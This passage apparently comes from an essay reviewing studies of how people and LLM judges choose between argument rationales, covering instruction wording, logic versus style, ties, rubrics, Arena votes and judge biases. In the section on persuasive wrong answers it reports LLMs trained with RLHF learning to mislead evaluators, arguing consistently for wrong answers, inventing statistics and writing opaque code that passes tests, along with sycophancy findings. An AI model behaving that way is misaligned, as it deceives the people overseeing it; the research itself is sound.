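The wording "justified their answer best" directs raters' attention to the support for the answer, which is what the method is supposed to measure. Marcoci and colleagues first told raters that the teams had to "provide the correct answer to each problem" and then give a rationale, but they didn't say whether a wrong answer could be the better justified one. Some raters may reasonably have assumed that it couldn't, and so tried to solve the puzzle first. Others may just as reasonably have judged the reasons alone.

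The two forecasting studies used different wording again, asking how useful or helpful a rationale was, so their low correlations could be partly due to the wording as well as to luck.

### Two questions about the same arguments

Toledo and colleagues came close to testing the effect of wording by asking two questions about the same arguments. Some raters judged single arguments for use in a speech, and others chose which of two arguments most people would prefer. The argument chosen in the comparison also had the higher individual score in 75% of pairs, and in 84% of pairs whose individual scores differed by more than 0.5.

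The average kappa was 0.42 for the pairs and 0.10 for the single arguments, but the tasks differed in more than their wording. Raters compared two arguments in one task and judged one in the other. The researchers had also left out pairs with similar individual scores, which removed many of the hardest choices. Raters of pairs answered test questions about which argument was better and saw a warning when they got one wrong, while the test questions for single arguments only checked whether raters had understood which side the argument was on.

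Gretz and colleagues' results suggest that changes in wording affect close pairs the most. The researchers compared scores from the speech question with the choices of seven raters per pair, who were asked only to pick the better argument. When two scores were at most 0.25 apart, the higher-scoring argument won 66% of the time. When they were more than 0.75 apart, it always won. These percentages exclude pairs on which fewer than 70% of the raters agreed, so the match would have been worse if all pairs had been included.

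Results can vary even when the wording stays the same. Toledo and colleagues had raters judge 500 pairs of arguments again a few months later, with the same wording and quality checks. The share of raters who preferred a given argument had a correlation of 0.81 between the two rounds. An experiment on wording would also need to repeat the original wording, since otherwise researchers could mistake ordinary variation between groups of raters for an effect of the new wording.

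### Do raters keep logic and style apart?

If raters can't separate logic from style, asking them to judge only logic won't help much. Gienapp and colleagues' corpus is the best place to check whether they can, because it was built by asking raters about logic, style and usefulness in separate tasks. For each question, raters saw a good and a bad example, with explanations. The bad example for logic was an argument against abortion that relied on the "sanctity of life" without defining it, and the bad example for style was a text full of typos.

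The researchers turned the choices into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows the correlations between these scores, next to the correlations from an earlier study in which three experts rated different arguments on all the dimensions.

| Dimensions compared | Gienapp and colleagues' raters | Experts in the earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Logical and rhetorical | 0.63 | 0.81 |
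| Rhetorical and dialectical | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Logical and dialectical | 0.55 | 0.78 |

All the correlations are high. Gienapp and colleagues also calculated that a single underlying score could account for 73% of the variation in the three sets of scores, compared with 33% for three unrelated sets and 100% for three identical ones. They conclude that the dimensions probably depend on a general quality of the argument.

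The experts' ratings on different dimensions were even more closely correlated than the online workers'. Each expert rated one text on every dimension, so a good or bad overall impression could easily have affected all the ratings. The online workers' scores are also noisier, because only one person judged each pair, and noise lowers correlations. The experts may therefore be no worse than the online workers at separating logic from style.

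Even with a correlation of 0.63, the question could still matter, because one argument would score higher on logic and the other on style in about 28% of pairs, by the same conversion as for the forecasts. Some of that 28% must be noise, so the question probably changed the winner in a smaller share of pairs. But the Linda pair belongs in that group, because one argument has better logic and the other has better style, and a study could deliberately include many such pairs.

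Length may explain part of the overlap. Longer texts scored higher on all three questions, with correlations of 0.64 for logic, 0.65 for style and 0.63 for usefulness in a debate. Length was therefore at least as closely related to each score as the scores were to one another. The standard formula for holding a third quantity constant gives the correlation between logic and style among texts of similar length:

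(0.63 − 0.64 × 0.65) / √((1 − 0.64²)(1 − 0.65²)) ≈ 0.37

Gienapp and colleagues argue that the effect of length comes mostly from very short texts that deserved their low scores. The figures partly support this, since the correlations with length fall to between 0.28 and 0.37 among the 869 texts of more than 100 words. If the argument is right, the adjustment removes some of the real connection between logic and style along with the bias.

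None of this shows that raters confuse style with logic, because people who reason carefully may also write carefully, and then even perfect judges would give correlated scores for both. To find out, researchers would have to change only the style of an argument and see whether judgments of its logic changed too. The experiments with irrelevant brain scans and equations worked this way, but each asked for an overall judgment rather than a separate judgment of logic.

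### What "convincing" meant to experts and to the crowd

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, examined what people respond to when they say one argument is more convincing. They took 736 of Habernal and Gurevych's argument pairs for which three experts had rated both arguments on fifteen dimensions of quality. They then checked how often the argument the crowd found more convincing also had the higher expert rating, measuring the match with Kendall's tau, which is 0 if two orderings are unrelated and 1 if they agree perfectly.

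Choices of the more convincing argument best matched the experts' judgments of overall quality, at 0.64. The match was 0.59 for both cogency, the main logical dimension, and effectiveness, the main rhetorical one, and was lowest for emotional appeal, at 0.38. So the choices tracked an argument's logic no more closely than its persuasive power, at least as these experts judged them.

The reasons that raters gave were also hard to separate. In the 86 pairs where raters praised the winning argument for being clear, crisp or well written, the crowd's choices matched the experts' ratings of clarity at 0.68 and of cogency at 0.70. Wachsmuth and colleagues conclude that some of the theoretical dimensions are hard to separate in practice.

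They also tested whether a detailed set of criteria makes lay raters judge as experts do. They had 102 online workers rate 304 arguments on the same fifteen dimensions, with ten ratings per argument. They then compared the average ratings with the experts' using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.54 for whether the language was appropriate and 0.43 for overall quality, but only 0.27 for cogency and 0.13 for effectiveness.

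The figure for cogency was also unstable. When the researchers split the ratings into two sets of five, agreement with the experts was 0.38 for one set and 0.05 for the other. Giving more weight to reliable raters brought the figures closer, to 0.37 and 0.27. The raters scored single arguments rather than choosing between two, but the results suggest that defining logic in the instructions may not be enough for novices to judge it well.

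### Allowing a tie

Habernal and Gurevych let raters call two arguments equally convincing, and about one pair in five (3,289 of 16,081) got that label. Marcoci and colleagues suspect that such an option would have greatly increased agreement among their own raters. They didn't test this, and there is some reason to doubt it, since Habernal and Gurevych found that people judge "equal" less consistently than "better".

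Letting raters answer "equal" can change choice accuracy without changing how well they judge. Suppose a rater can tell which rationale is better in 24% of pairs and guesses in the rest. If forced to choose, the rater is right in 62% of pairs. If the rater instead answers "equal" in half of the pairs they would have guessed, they make a choice in 62% of all pairs and the right choice in 43% of all pairs, so choice accuracy is 43/62, or 69%. Counting each "equal" as half right brings it back to 62%.

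Forcing a choice also preserves weak impressions. A rater who leans slightly towards the correct rationale may well answer "equal" if allowed to, which hides that preference from the researcher. A separate button for how close the choice was would let raters report a near tie without losing the preference.

Raters may not call two rationales "equal" just because they are tied on correctness. The Linda proof and a lucky "yes" both give the right answer, but the proof is much better reasoned.

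### Hiding answers and using rubrics

Researchers can hide the correct answer from raters, and they can also hide the answer that each rationale defends. The experiments on the heart operation give a good reason to hide the correct answer, but they involved single decisions, so they don't show how much hiding it changes choice accuracy. Marcoci and colleagues hid the correct answer from all their raters, so their results don't show this either.

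Hiding the answer that a rationale defends is harder, because deleting the word "yes" from the Linda proof wouldn't disguise its conclusion. Pairing rationales that defend the same answer serves a similar purpose, and Habernal and Gurevych did roughly this when they compared arguments for the same side. Gleize and colleagues mixed 3,075 same-side pairs with 2,622 opposite-side pairs, but their kappa of 0.33 covers both kinds, so it doesn't show whether sharing a conclusion made the choices more consistent.

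A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a text. It could remind raters to look for a missing step, but it could also give style more weight. Suppose raters give 1 to 3 points each for logic, credibility, appropriate style and arrangement. The plain Linda proof might get 3, 2, 2 and 2, for a total of 9. The polished rationale might get 1 for logic and 3 for everything else, and win with 10. A rater with no rubric could have decided that the failed argument outweighs everything else.

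None of the studies discussed here gave some raters a rubric and others a bare question for the same pairs of rationales. Ocampo and colleagues came closest, but they tested AI systems, using instructions with and without definitions of each dimension on Gienapp and colleagues' pairs. The evidence for rubrics with human raters isn't encouraging, since Gienapp and colleagues note that even the three experts who used the fifteen dimensions reached alphas of only 0.26 to 0.51.

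### Training, written reasons and pay

Marcoci and colleagues didn't train their raters, but they suggest that training could help when applying the method to other topics. The experts chose more accurately than the novices, but this is weak evidence of how an hour of training would affect a novice's accuracy, because the two groups differed in much more than an hour of training.

Toledo and colleagues gave their raters something close to training. At least a fifth of each rater's judgments were on test questions, and they excluded anyone who failed at least 30% of these. In the later rounds, the "correct" choice on a test question was the one that at least 90% of earlier raters had made. This could teach raters to judge as the majority does, which suits a study of what most people prefer, but for rationales it would reinforce whatever mistakes the majority shares. Researchers could instead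 have raters practise on puzzles with known solutions, though raters might learn to recognise those solutions without getting better at judging other arguments.

Habernal and Gurevych required raters to write a reason of 30 to 140 characters for every choice, which helped them catch careless work. Of about 85,000 submissions, they rejected 1,161 from raters who had, for example, pasted the same reason repeatedly or argued for their own opinion.

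Written reasons also show what raters noticed. In one pair, an argument for compulsory physical education included the unsourced claim that 112,000 people had died so far that year because of a lack of exercise. One rater preferred this argument because it "uses statistics, and doesn't make assumptions". The rater's choice alone would not have shown how little they had checked.

However, raters' reasons can be hard to interpret. Wachsmuth and colleagues analysed 736 pairs, and the most common label, applied to 536 of them, was that the winning argument had more details, facts or examples, or better reasoning. We can't tell from such a broad label whether the raters were responding to logic or to length.

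Elaraby and colleagues also asked raters for a sentence or two about each choice, to make sure they thought critically. Neither they nor Habernal and Gurevych compared raters who wrote reasons with raters who only clicked, so we don't know whether writing a reason improves the choice. It does take time, and the novices' median of 9 seconds per pair would hardly be enough to type a sentence.

None of the studies compared a flat rate, such as Gienapp and colleagues' 8 cents for five comparisons, with payment for correct choices. On puzzles, paying raters to pick the more accurate answer would encourage them to solve the problem, which could raise choice accuracy without improving their judgment of reasons. Debates have no correct choice to reward, and a bonus for agreeing with other raters would lead raters to answer every question by guessing what most people prefer.

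Gretz and colleagues instead offered writers a bonus for any argument that raters thought a speaker would be likely to use unchanged. This gives writers a direct reason to produce whatever raters reward, so anyone who collects rationales this way should check that the highest-rated ones are also the best reasoned.

### Rewriting the question about Linda

A researcher who wanted to compare the plain proof with the polished "cannot tell" might begin with an instruction like this:

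> Two people answered the puzzle below. Which answer is more convincing?

The findings above suggest a longer version:

> Two people answered the puzzle below and gave reasons. Choose the text whose reasons better support its answer. A wrong answer can have better reasons than a right one. Before you choose, check whether each text deals with every possibility the puzzle leaves open. Do not give credit for length, technical language or a confident tone. You must choose one text, but you can tick a box to say it was a close call. Then write one sentence naming the step that decided your choice.

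With the first change, raters judge how well a rationale supports the answer instead of how "convincing" it is. The crowd's judgments of what was convincing matched the experts' ratings of logic and of persuasive power equally well, so raters asked for the more convincing text have no reason to prefer the proof if the other text persuades them.

The sentence about wrong answers clarifies a point that Marcoci and colleagues' instructions left unclear. It may lower choice accuracy, because a rater who has solved the puzzle might now choose the students' argument about widows over a lucky "yes". That would be an improvement for a researcher who wants to measure reasoning, but someone who only wants to find the right answer would do better without the sentence.

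With the new version, raters make one check instead of applying a full rubric, so credibility and arrangement cannot outweigh logic. The check is deliberately general because telling raters to try the puzzle with Linda married and then unmarried would give them the proof, and they would no longer need to judge either text.

The instructions warn raters about length and tone, which have misled readers elsewhere. The warning may have little effect, since people can't always ignore something when told to. Comparing texts of similar length, as Toledo and colleagues did, is a safer way to deal with length.

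The box for close calls lets raters record doubt while still making a choice. The final sentence is meant to show whether the rater found the gap in the polished rationale or only liked its wording. Asking for a particular step should produce fewer vague answers such as "better reasoning".

A researcher could test the new version by randomly giving each rater one of the two instructions and using the same pairs for both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in choice accuracy from 62% to 67%, the study would need about 1,400 independent choices per version. It would actually need more, because many choices would involve the same rationales and so would not be independent. The pairs should also include some in which the better reasoning ends in the wrong answer.

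## Does the method work when AI writes the rationales or judges them?

An LLM that writes rationales may have learned what raters like from earlier raters' choices, and one that judges rationales may already be able to answer the question without them. The evidence on these two problems comes from different experiments.

### How people's choices rank and train AI systems

Many of the choices between AI-written answers come from a public website called Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed LLMs side by side, and votes for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the names and uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. Developers also use such choices to train LLMs, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Towards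 Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) explains. They first train a second program, the preference model, to predict which of two responses people would choose. They then adjust the LLM until its responses score highly with the preference model. This reinforces whatever the raters preferred, even where they chose the worse response by mistake.

Visitors to Arena vote for the response they prefer, which may not be the one that better justifies its answer. Their votes are therefore only indirect evidence about the forced-choice method.

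Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, came closer by using only questions that call for reasoning. They used 1,367 questions on mathematics and logic from Arena, and 80 from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for LLMs. They scored the rationales on twelve attributes, trained a program to predict the winner from the scores, and measured how much each attribute contributed to the predictions. The best predictors were correctness, plausibility and completeness. They defined a plausible rationale as one that sounded right, whether or not it was correct.

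The researchers repeated the analysis with scores from three LLMs and from three of the authors. Across two sets of questions, this produced eight lists of the five most influential attributes. Correctness is on all eight, completeness on seven and plausibility on five.

This is encouraging, but "correctness" here is the scorer's opinion. If both the voter and the LLM that scores the rationale miss a fluent mistake, the analysis will count it as a vote for correctness. The three authors could judge more carefully, but they scored only a sample and didn't report how well they agreed with one another. Oddly, in two of the MT-Bench lists, rationales that were consistent with the question were less likely to win, which may be chance in so small a set. A list of influential attributes also doesn't show how often the correct rationale won.

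*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) suggests that raters can judge different qualities of a proof separately when asked to. Pairs of annotators compared AI-written proofs on five dimensions and regularly preferred one proof on some dimensions and the other on the rest.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Earlier research was more worrying. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness, and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. They used the labels to predict people's choices. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer truthful responses, but also responses that matched the user's own beliefs. Each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points.

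Sharma and colleagues also paired responses that corrected a user's mistaken belief with well-written ones that confirmed it. They found that people usually preferred the truthful response, but not reliably. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisited this explanation using three preference datasets and found a weaker pattern. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

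Training can make a modest weakness in the raters much worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how people judged LLMs' work before and after the LLMs were trained with RLHF. In one task, an LLM chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by an LLM worked, and could run their own tests on it.

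| Source of the training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages: people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages: Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The LLMs' accuracy barely improved in any of these cases. With the first signal, evaluators' overall error rate on the passages rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

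Before training, the LLM sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and readers noticed. Afterwards it argued consistently for its wrong answers, and in one case it supported a claim about academic publishing with invented statistics. An evaluator wrote "Agree!" and thought the statistics showed that the answer was correct. The programs the LLM wrote after training were harder to read and still passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained LLMs on the true answers instead, the LLMs became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. So the flawed signal probably caused the problem, rather than training itself.

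The time limit surely contributed. The passages were roughly 3,700 words long, which takes about 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to rely largely on the argument they were given. They also judged one answer at a time, and seeing a rival rationale might have exposed some of the mistakes. The LLMs were small even by the standards of 2024. Still, this is the clearest experimental case of writers learning what raters reward. Choice accuracy measured on rationales written by human teams may therefore not carry over to an LLM that has trained on people's choices.

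### How often people pick the more correct answer

Recent measurements suggest that raters' preferences do track correctness, but loosely. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared answers from two versions of an AI assistant, with the background material beside them. They called 39 of the 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they chose the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times (72%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%). If each tie counts as half right, the figure is 63%. However, an LLM assigned the correctness scores, so some of the 16 disagreements may be the LLM's mistakes.

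A much larger check found a weaker connection. In July 2026, Arena reported on more than 1.3 million factual claims it had extracted from about 130,000 of its text comparisons. Search programs checked the claims and judged 87% of them true. Across LLMs, preference scores had only a weak positive correlation with factual accuracy, and most of the LLMs that people liked best dropped in score when accuracy counted for more.

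The correlation compares whole LLMs, so voters could still tend to pick the more accurate of two particular answers. Arena published no figure for that, although one could be calculated from its data. The share of true claims is also a poor measure of whether an answer is right. An LLM that declines to answer makes no false claims, but voters reasonably dislike it when an LLM does that.

Voters also respond to presentation. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes on a similar site run by the French government. Using one standard deviation more bold text than the competing answer was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to about 53%. The association was slightly larger for a more varied vocabulary.

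When the researchers adjusted the ranking for such features, 36 of the 116 LLMs moved by at least ten places. But the adjusted ranking didn't match outside tests of ability any better than the raw one. Some of the apparent preference for formatting may therefore be a preference for better answers, which also tend to have more formatting.

Raters' own explanations leave the same doubt. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 49.4% of written reasons for a preference contained words about correctness, such as "accurate" or "wrong", and 31.2% contained words about length. But a rater can sincerely call an answer accurate and be mistaken, particularly on a technical subject. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that someone who doesn't understand the code they are judging may judge it by its style instead.

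### A program that counts words

Programs other than LLMs can also rate rationales. Marcoci and colleagues used their regression on the wording of rationales to score new ones. They trained it on some of the rationales, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

The method worked fairly well on new rationales for problems it had been trained on. Its predicted win rates correlated with the real ones at more than 0.5, and they tracked accuracy better than word count did. On unfamiliar problems, it at best did about as well as word count. The version trained on novices' choices carried over better than the one trained on experts', probably because it used only two very general features.

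The two tests differ because a program can learn about the right answer to one problem without learning what makes an argument good. Given enough rationales for the Linda puzzle, it could learn that those containing "if not" tend to win, because the proof has to consider the case where Linda is unmarried. That would help it score another rationale for the same puzzle, but not one about the number of sweets in a jar.

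### Agreeing with people

An LLM used as a rater, often called an LLM judge, can at least process the whole argument. Ocampo and colleagues tested twelve LLMs, with 7 to 104 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on Gienapp and colleagues' debate arguments. Some prompts only named the dimension to judge, others broke it down into definitions and questions, and others added three examples that people had already judged. A version of Llama with 70 billion parameters agreed best with people's choices, with a kappa of 0.493. When the researchers turned the choices into scores, the correlation between the LLM's scores and people's was between 0.33 and 0.48, depending on the type of correlation.

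The LLMs were consistent, giving different verdicts on at most 7.75% of pairs over three runs. But only one person judged each pair, so we don't know how well a second person would have agreed with the first. A kappa of 0.493 might be close to the best any rater could do.

Agreement with human raters also doesn't show whether the LLMs chose well, since debates have no answer key. On the puzzles, novices chose correctly 62.2% of the time, so a program that was always right would agree with a novice on 62.2% of the scored pairs, for a kappa of only about 0.24. A program that agreed with novices on 75% of pairs would have a much higher kappa, but its accuracy could be anything from about 37% to 87%, depending on whether it disagreed with them when they were right or when they were wrong. The judge with the higher kappa could therefore easily be the less accurate one.

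Training a judge on people's verdicts makes this problem worse because, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes, the judge inherits the biases in those verdicts. As with human raters, averaging over several judges can't remove an error they share (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 2026). *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that errors that occur together can even raise a judge's reliability statistics. Researchers therefore need the correct answers to measure how accurate a judge is.

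LLM judges also have biases of their own. Arena (2026) found that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

### What a judge does with the reasoning

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked LLM judges whether answers to short factual questions, such as when Toyota first came to the United States, were correct. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning behind it. The 500 questions had known correct answers, and Qwen3-8B, the small LLM that answered them, got 23.2% right.

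The judges saw one answer at a time, but their verdicts allow a rough estimate of how they would do on pairs. Suppose a judge sees one right and one wrong answer, picks the one it accepts, and tosses a coin if it accepts both or neither. Its choice accuracy is then

50% + (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / 2

The table does this for four of the judges. Each cell gives the figure for the answer alone, followed by the figure with the reasoning.

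| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Implied choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84%, then 96% | 50%, then 86% | 67%, then 55% |
| GPT-4o | 89%, then 83% | 30%, then 29% | 79%, then 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91%, then 75% | 45%, then 23% | 73%, then 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91%, then 56% | 29%, then 8% | 81%, then 74% |

After seeing the reasoning, the weakest judge, Qwen3-8B, began accepting almost every answer, and its implied choice accuracy fell nearly to chance. It was judging its own answers, but other weak judges did much the same. The stronger judges became more sceptical. Reasoning can give a careful reader useful clues. For the Toyota question, the reasoning behind the wrong answer, 1958, mentioned that some sources give the correct year, 1957.

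Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning to judge better, and Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% when it saw the reasoning. But more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge could improve its score just by rejecting more answers. Claude also rejected 44% of the right answers after seeing the reasoning. On pairs with one right and one wrong answer, it would probably have done worse with the reasoning than without. The changes for GPT-4o and DeepSeek are small enough to be chance, since there were only 116 right answers.

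The opposite happened on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where 94% of the answers were right. When shown the reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted 99% of the answers, so 94.6% of its verdicts were correct even though it accepted most of the wrong answers. A judge can't get a high choice accuracy by accepting nearly everything, because every scored pair contains a better and a worse answer.

The researchers then inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In this test, GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning, 39.2% when the irrelevant statements came at the end, and only 18.4% when they came at the beginning. Their position should hardly matter this much, even if a reader might reasonably trust a rambling author less.

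All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers had them give verdicts without reasoning first. Newer LLMs that work through the problem might do better. But reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger LLM than Qwen3-8B, made every judge tested more likely to accept answers, so better writers may cancel out some of the gains from better judges.

### The order of the pair and the wording of the prompt

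Many LLM judges change their choice when the two texts swap places. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLMs each judged 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to choose, GPT-OSS-120b reversed its verdict least often, picking the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so most often, in 53%. Choosing at random would reverse the verdict in 50% of pairs.

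These reversals limit choice accuracy. If one text is better, a judge that picks the same position in both orders is right once and wrong once. Averaged over both orders, a judge that reverses 24% of its verdicts can be right at most 88% of the time, and one that reverses 53% at most 73.5%. Human voters seem not to favour either position overall. On the French site, the response labelled A won 49.94% of the votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed.

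*BayesJudge* (2026) compared three judges and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second text, GPT-4o-mini moderately preferred it, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference for it. If a researcher always placed the Linda proof second, a judge with a strong preference for that position would seem to reason very well. Researchers usually guard against this by asking in both orders and counting a tie if the verdict changes.

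Swapping the order of the texts doesn't help with biases toward features of the texts themselves, such as length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found that the preference for length was strong in cheap ones and absent in the most capable. It also argues that comparisons alone can't distinguish a preference for long texts from a tendency of long texts to be better. Pairs with known answers can help because they provide evidence of quality that doesn't depend on the judge.

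The prompt's contents can matter as much as the order. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had LLMs mark answers to physics questions, sometimes with a false solution in the prompt. The false solutions made the marks much less accurate, but the ranking of the answers stayed mostly the same. Gemini's marks had a rank correlation with human markers' of 0.85 when the prompt contained no solution and 0.74 when it contained a false one. This is reassuring for a method that only requires choosing the better of two answers, although a fall of that size would still change the winner in some close pairs.

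Wording can also lead a judge to pick more truthful responses. Sharma and colleagues had a preference model pick the best of many responses, and its picks became more truthful when they gave it a prompt in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Such effects are easier to test on models than on people, because nobody has to recruit new raters for each prompt.

### Solving the problem or judging the reasons

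An AI judge that can solve the Linda puzzle can simply pick the rationale with the right answer, as a human rater can. In the original experiment, the novices' modest scores limited how many of them could have done this. Current LLMs can solve most puzzles of this kind, so high choice accuracy is much weaker evidence that they are judging the reasoning.

This may not matter to someone who only wants the right answer. It is a problem on questions the judge can't answer, where its opinion of the reasoning would be most useful. Tu and colleagues doubt that a judge could judge the reasoning on such questions, since checking a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than checking an answer. They may be too pessimistic, because a reader can spot a contradiction in a forecast without knowing what will happen. In the forecasting studies, GPT-4o's marks for patterns of reasoning predicted accuracy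 to some extent, including on questions whose outcomes it couldn't have known.

The Qwen answers show that judges respond to the text around an answer. Claude accepted 91% of the right answers without their reasoning but only 56% with it, so it can't have been going by the answers alone. It may have rejected right answers that were reached through bad reasoning, which would be desirable if its job was to judge reasoning but a fault if its job was to judge answers. Or it may have become stricter whether or not the reasoning was sound. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody checked the reasoning behind each right answer.

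*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) removed the shortcut by using only correct solutions. An LLM judge compared two transcripts, each showing how a different LLM had solved a problem, and the researchers used its comparisons to predict how well the LLMs would do on harder problems. For 16 LLMs in four subjects, the predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.01 when the judge scored each transcript separately and 0.86 for a method that used simple features such as length. Predictions that used no information from the transcripts had about five times the error of those based on comparisons. So the judge found signs of ability in the transcripts other than correct answers and length.

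Some of those signs were in the reasoning. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the error rose three- to fourfold in science, coding and cybersecurity. In mathematics the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance.

However, the judge was assessing which LLM was more capable, and it can recognise a capable LLM by habits that have little to do with how well the LLM justifies a particular answer. These habits also change, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first LLMs trained to reason at length, which appeared in early 2025. A stricter test would pair two rationales by the same LLM for the same right answer, one of them with a step removed or made invalid, and show each pair in both orders. For Linda, the pair could be the full proof and a version that omits the case where she is unmarried.
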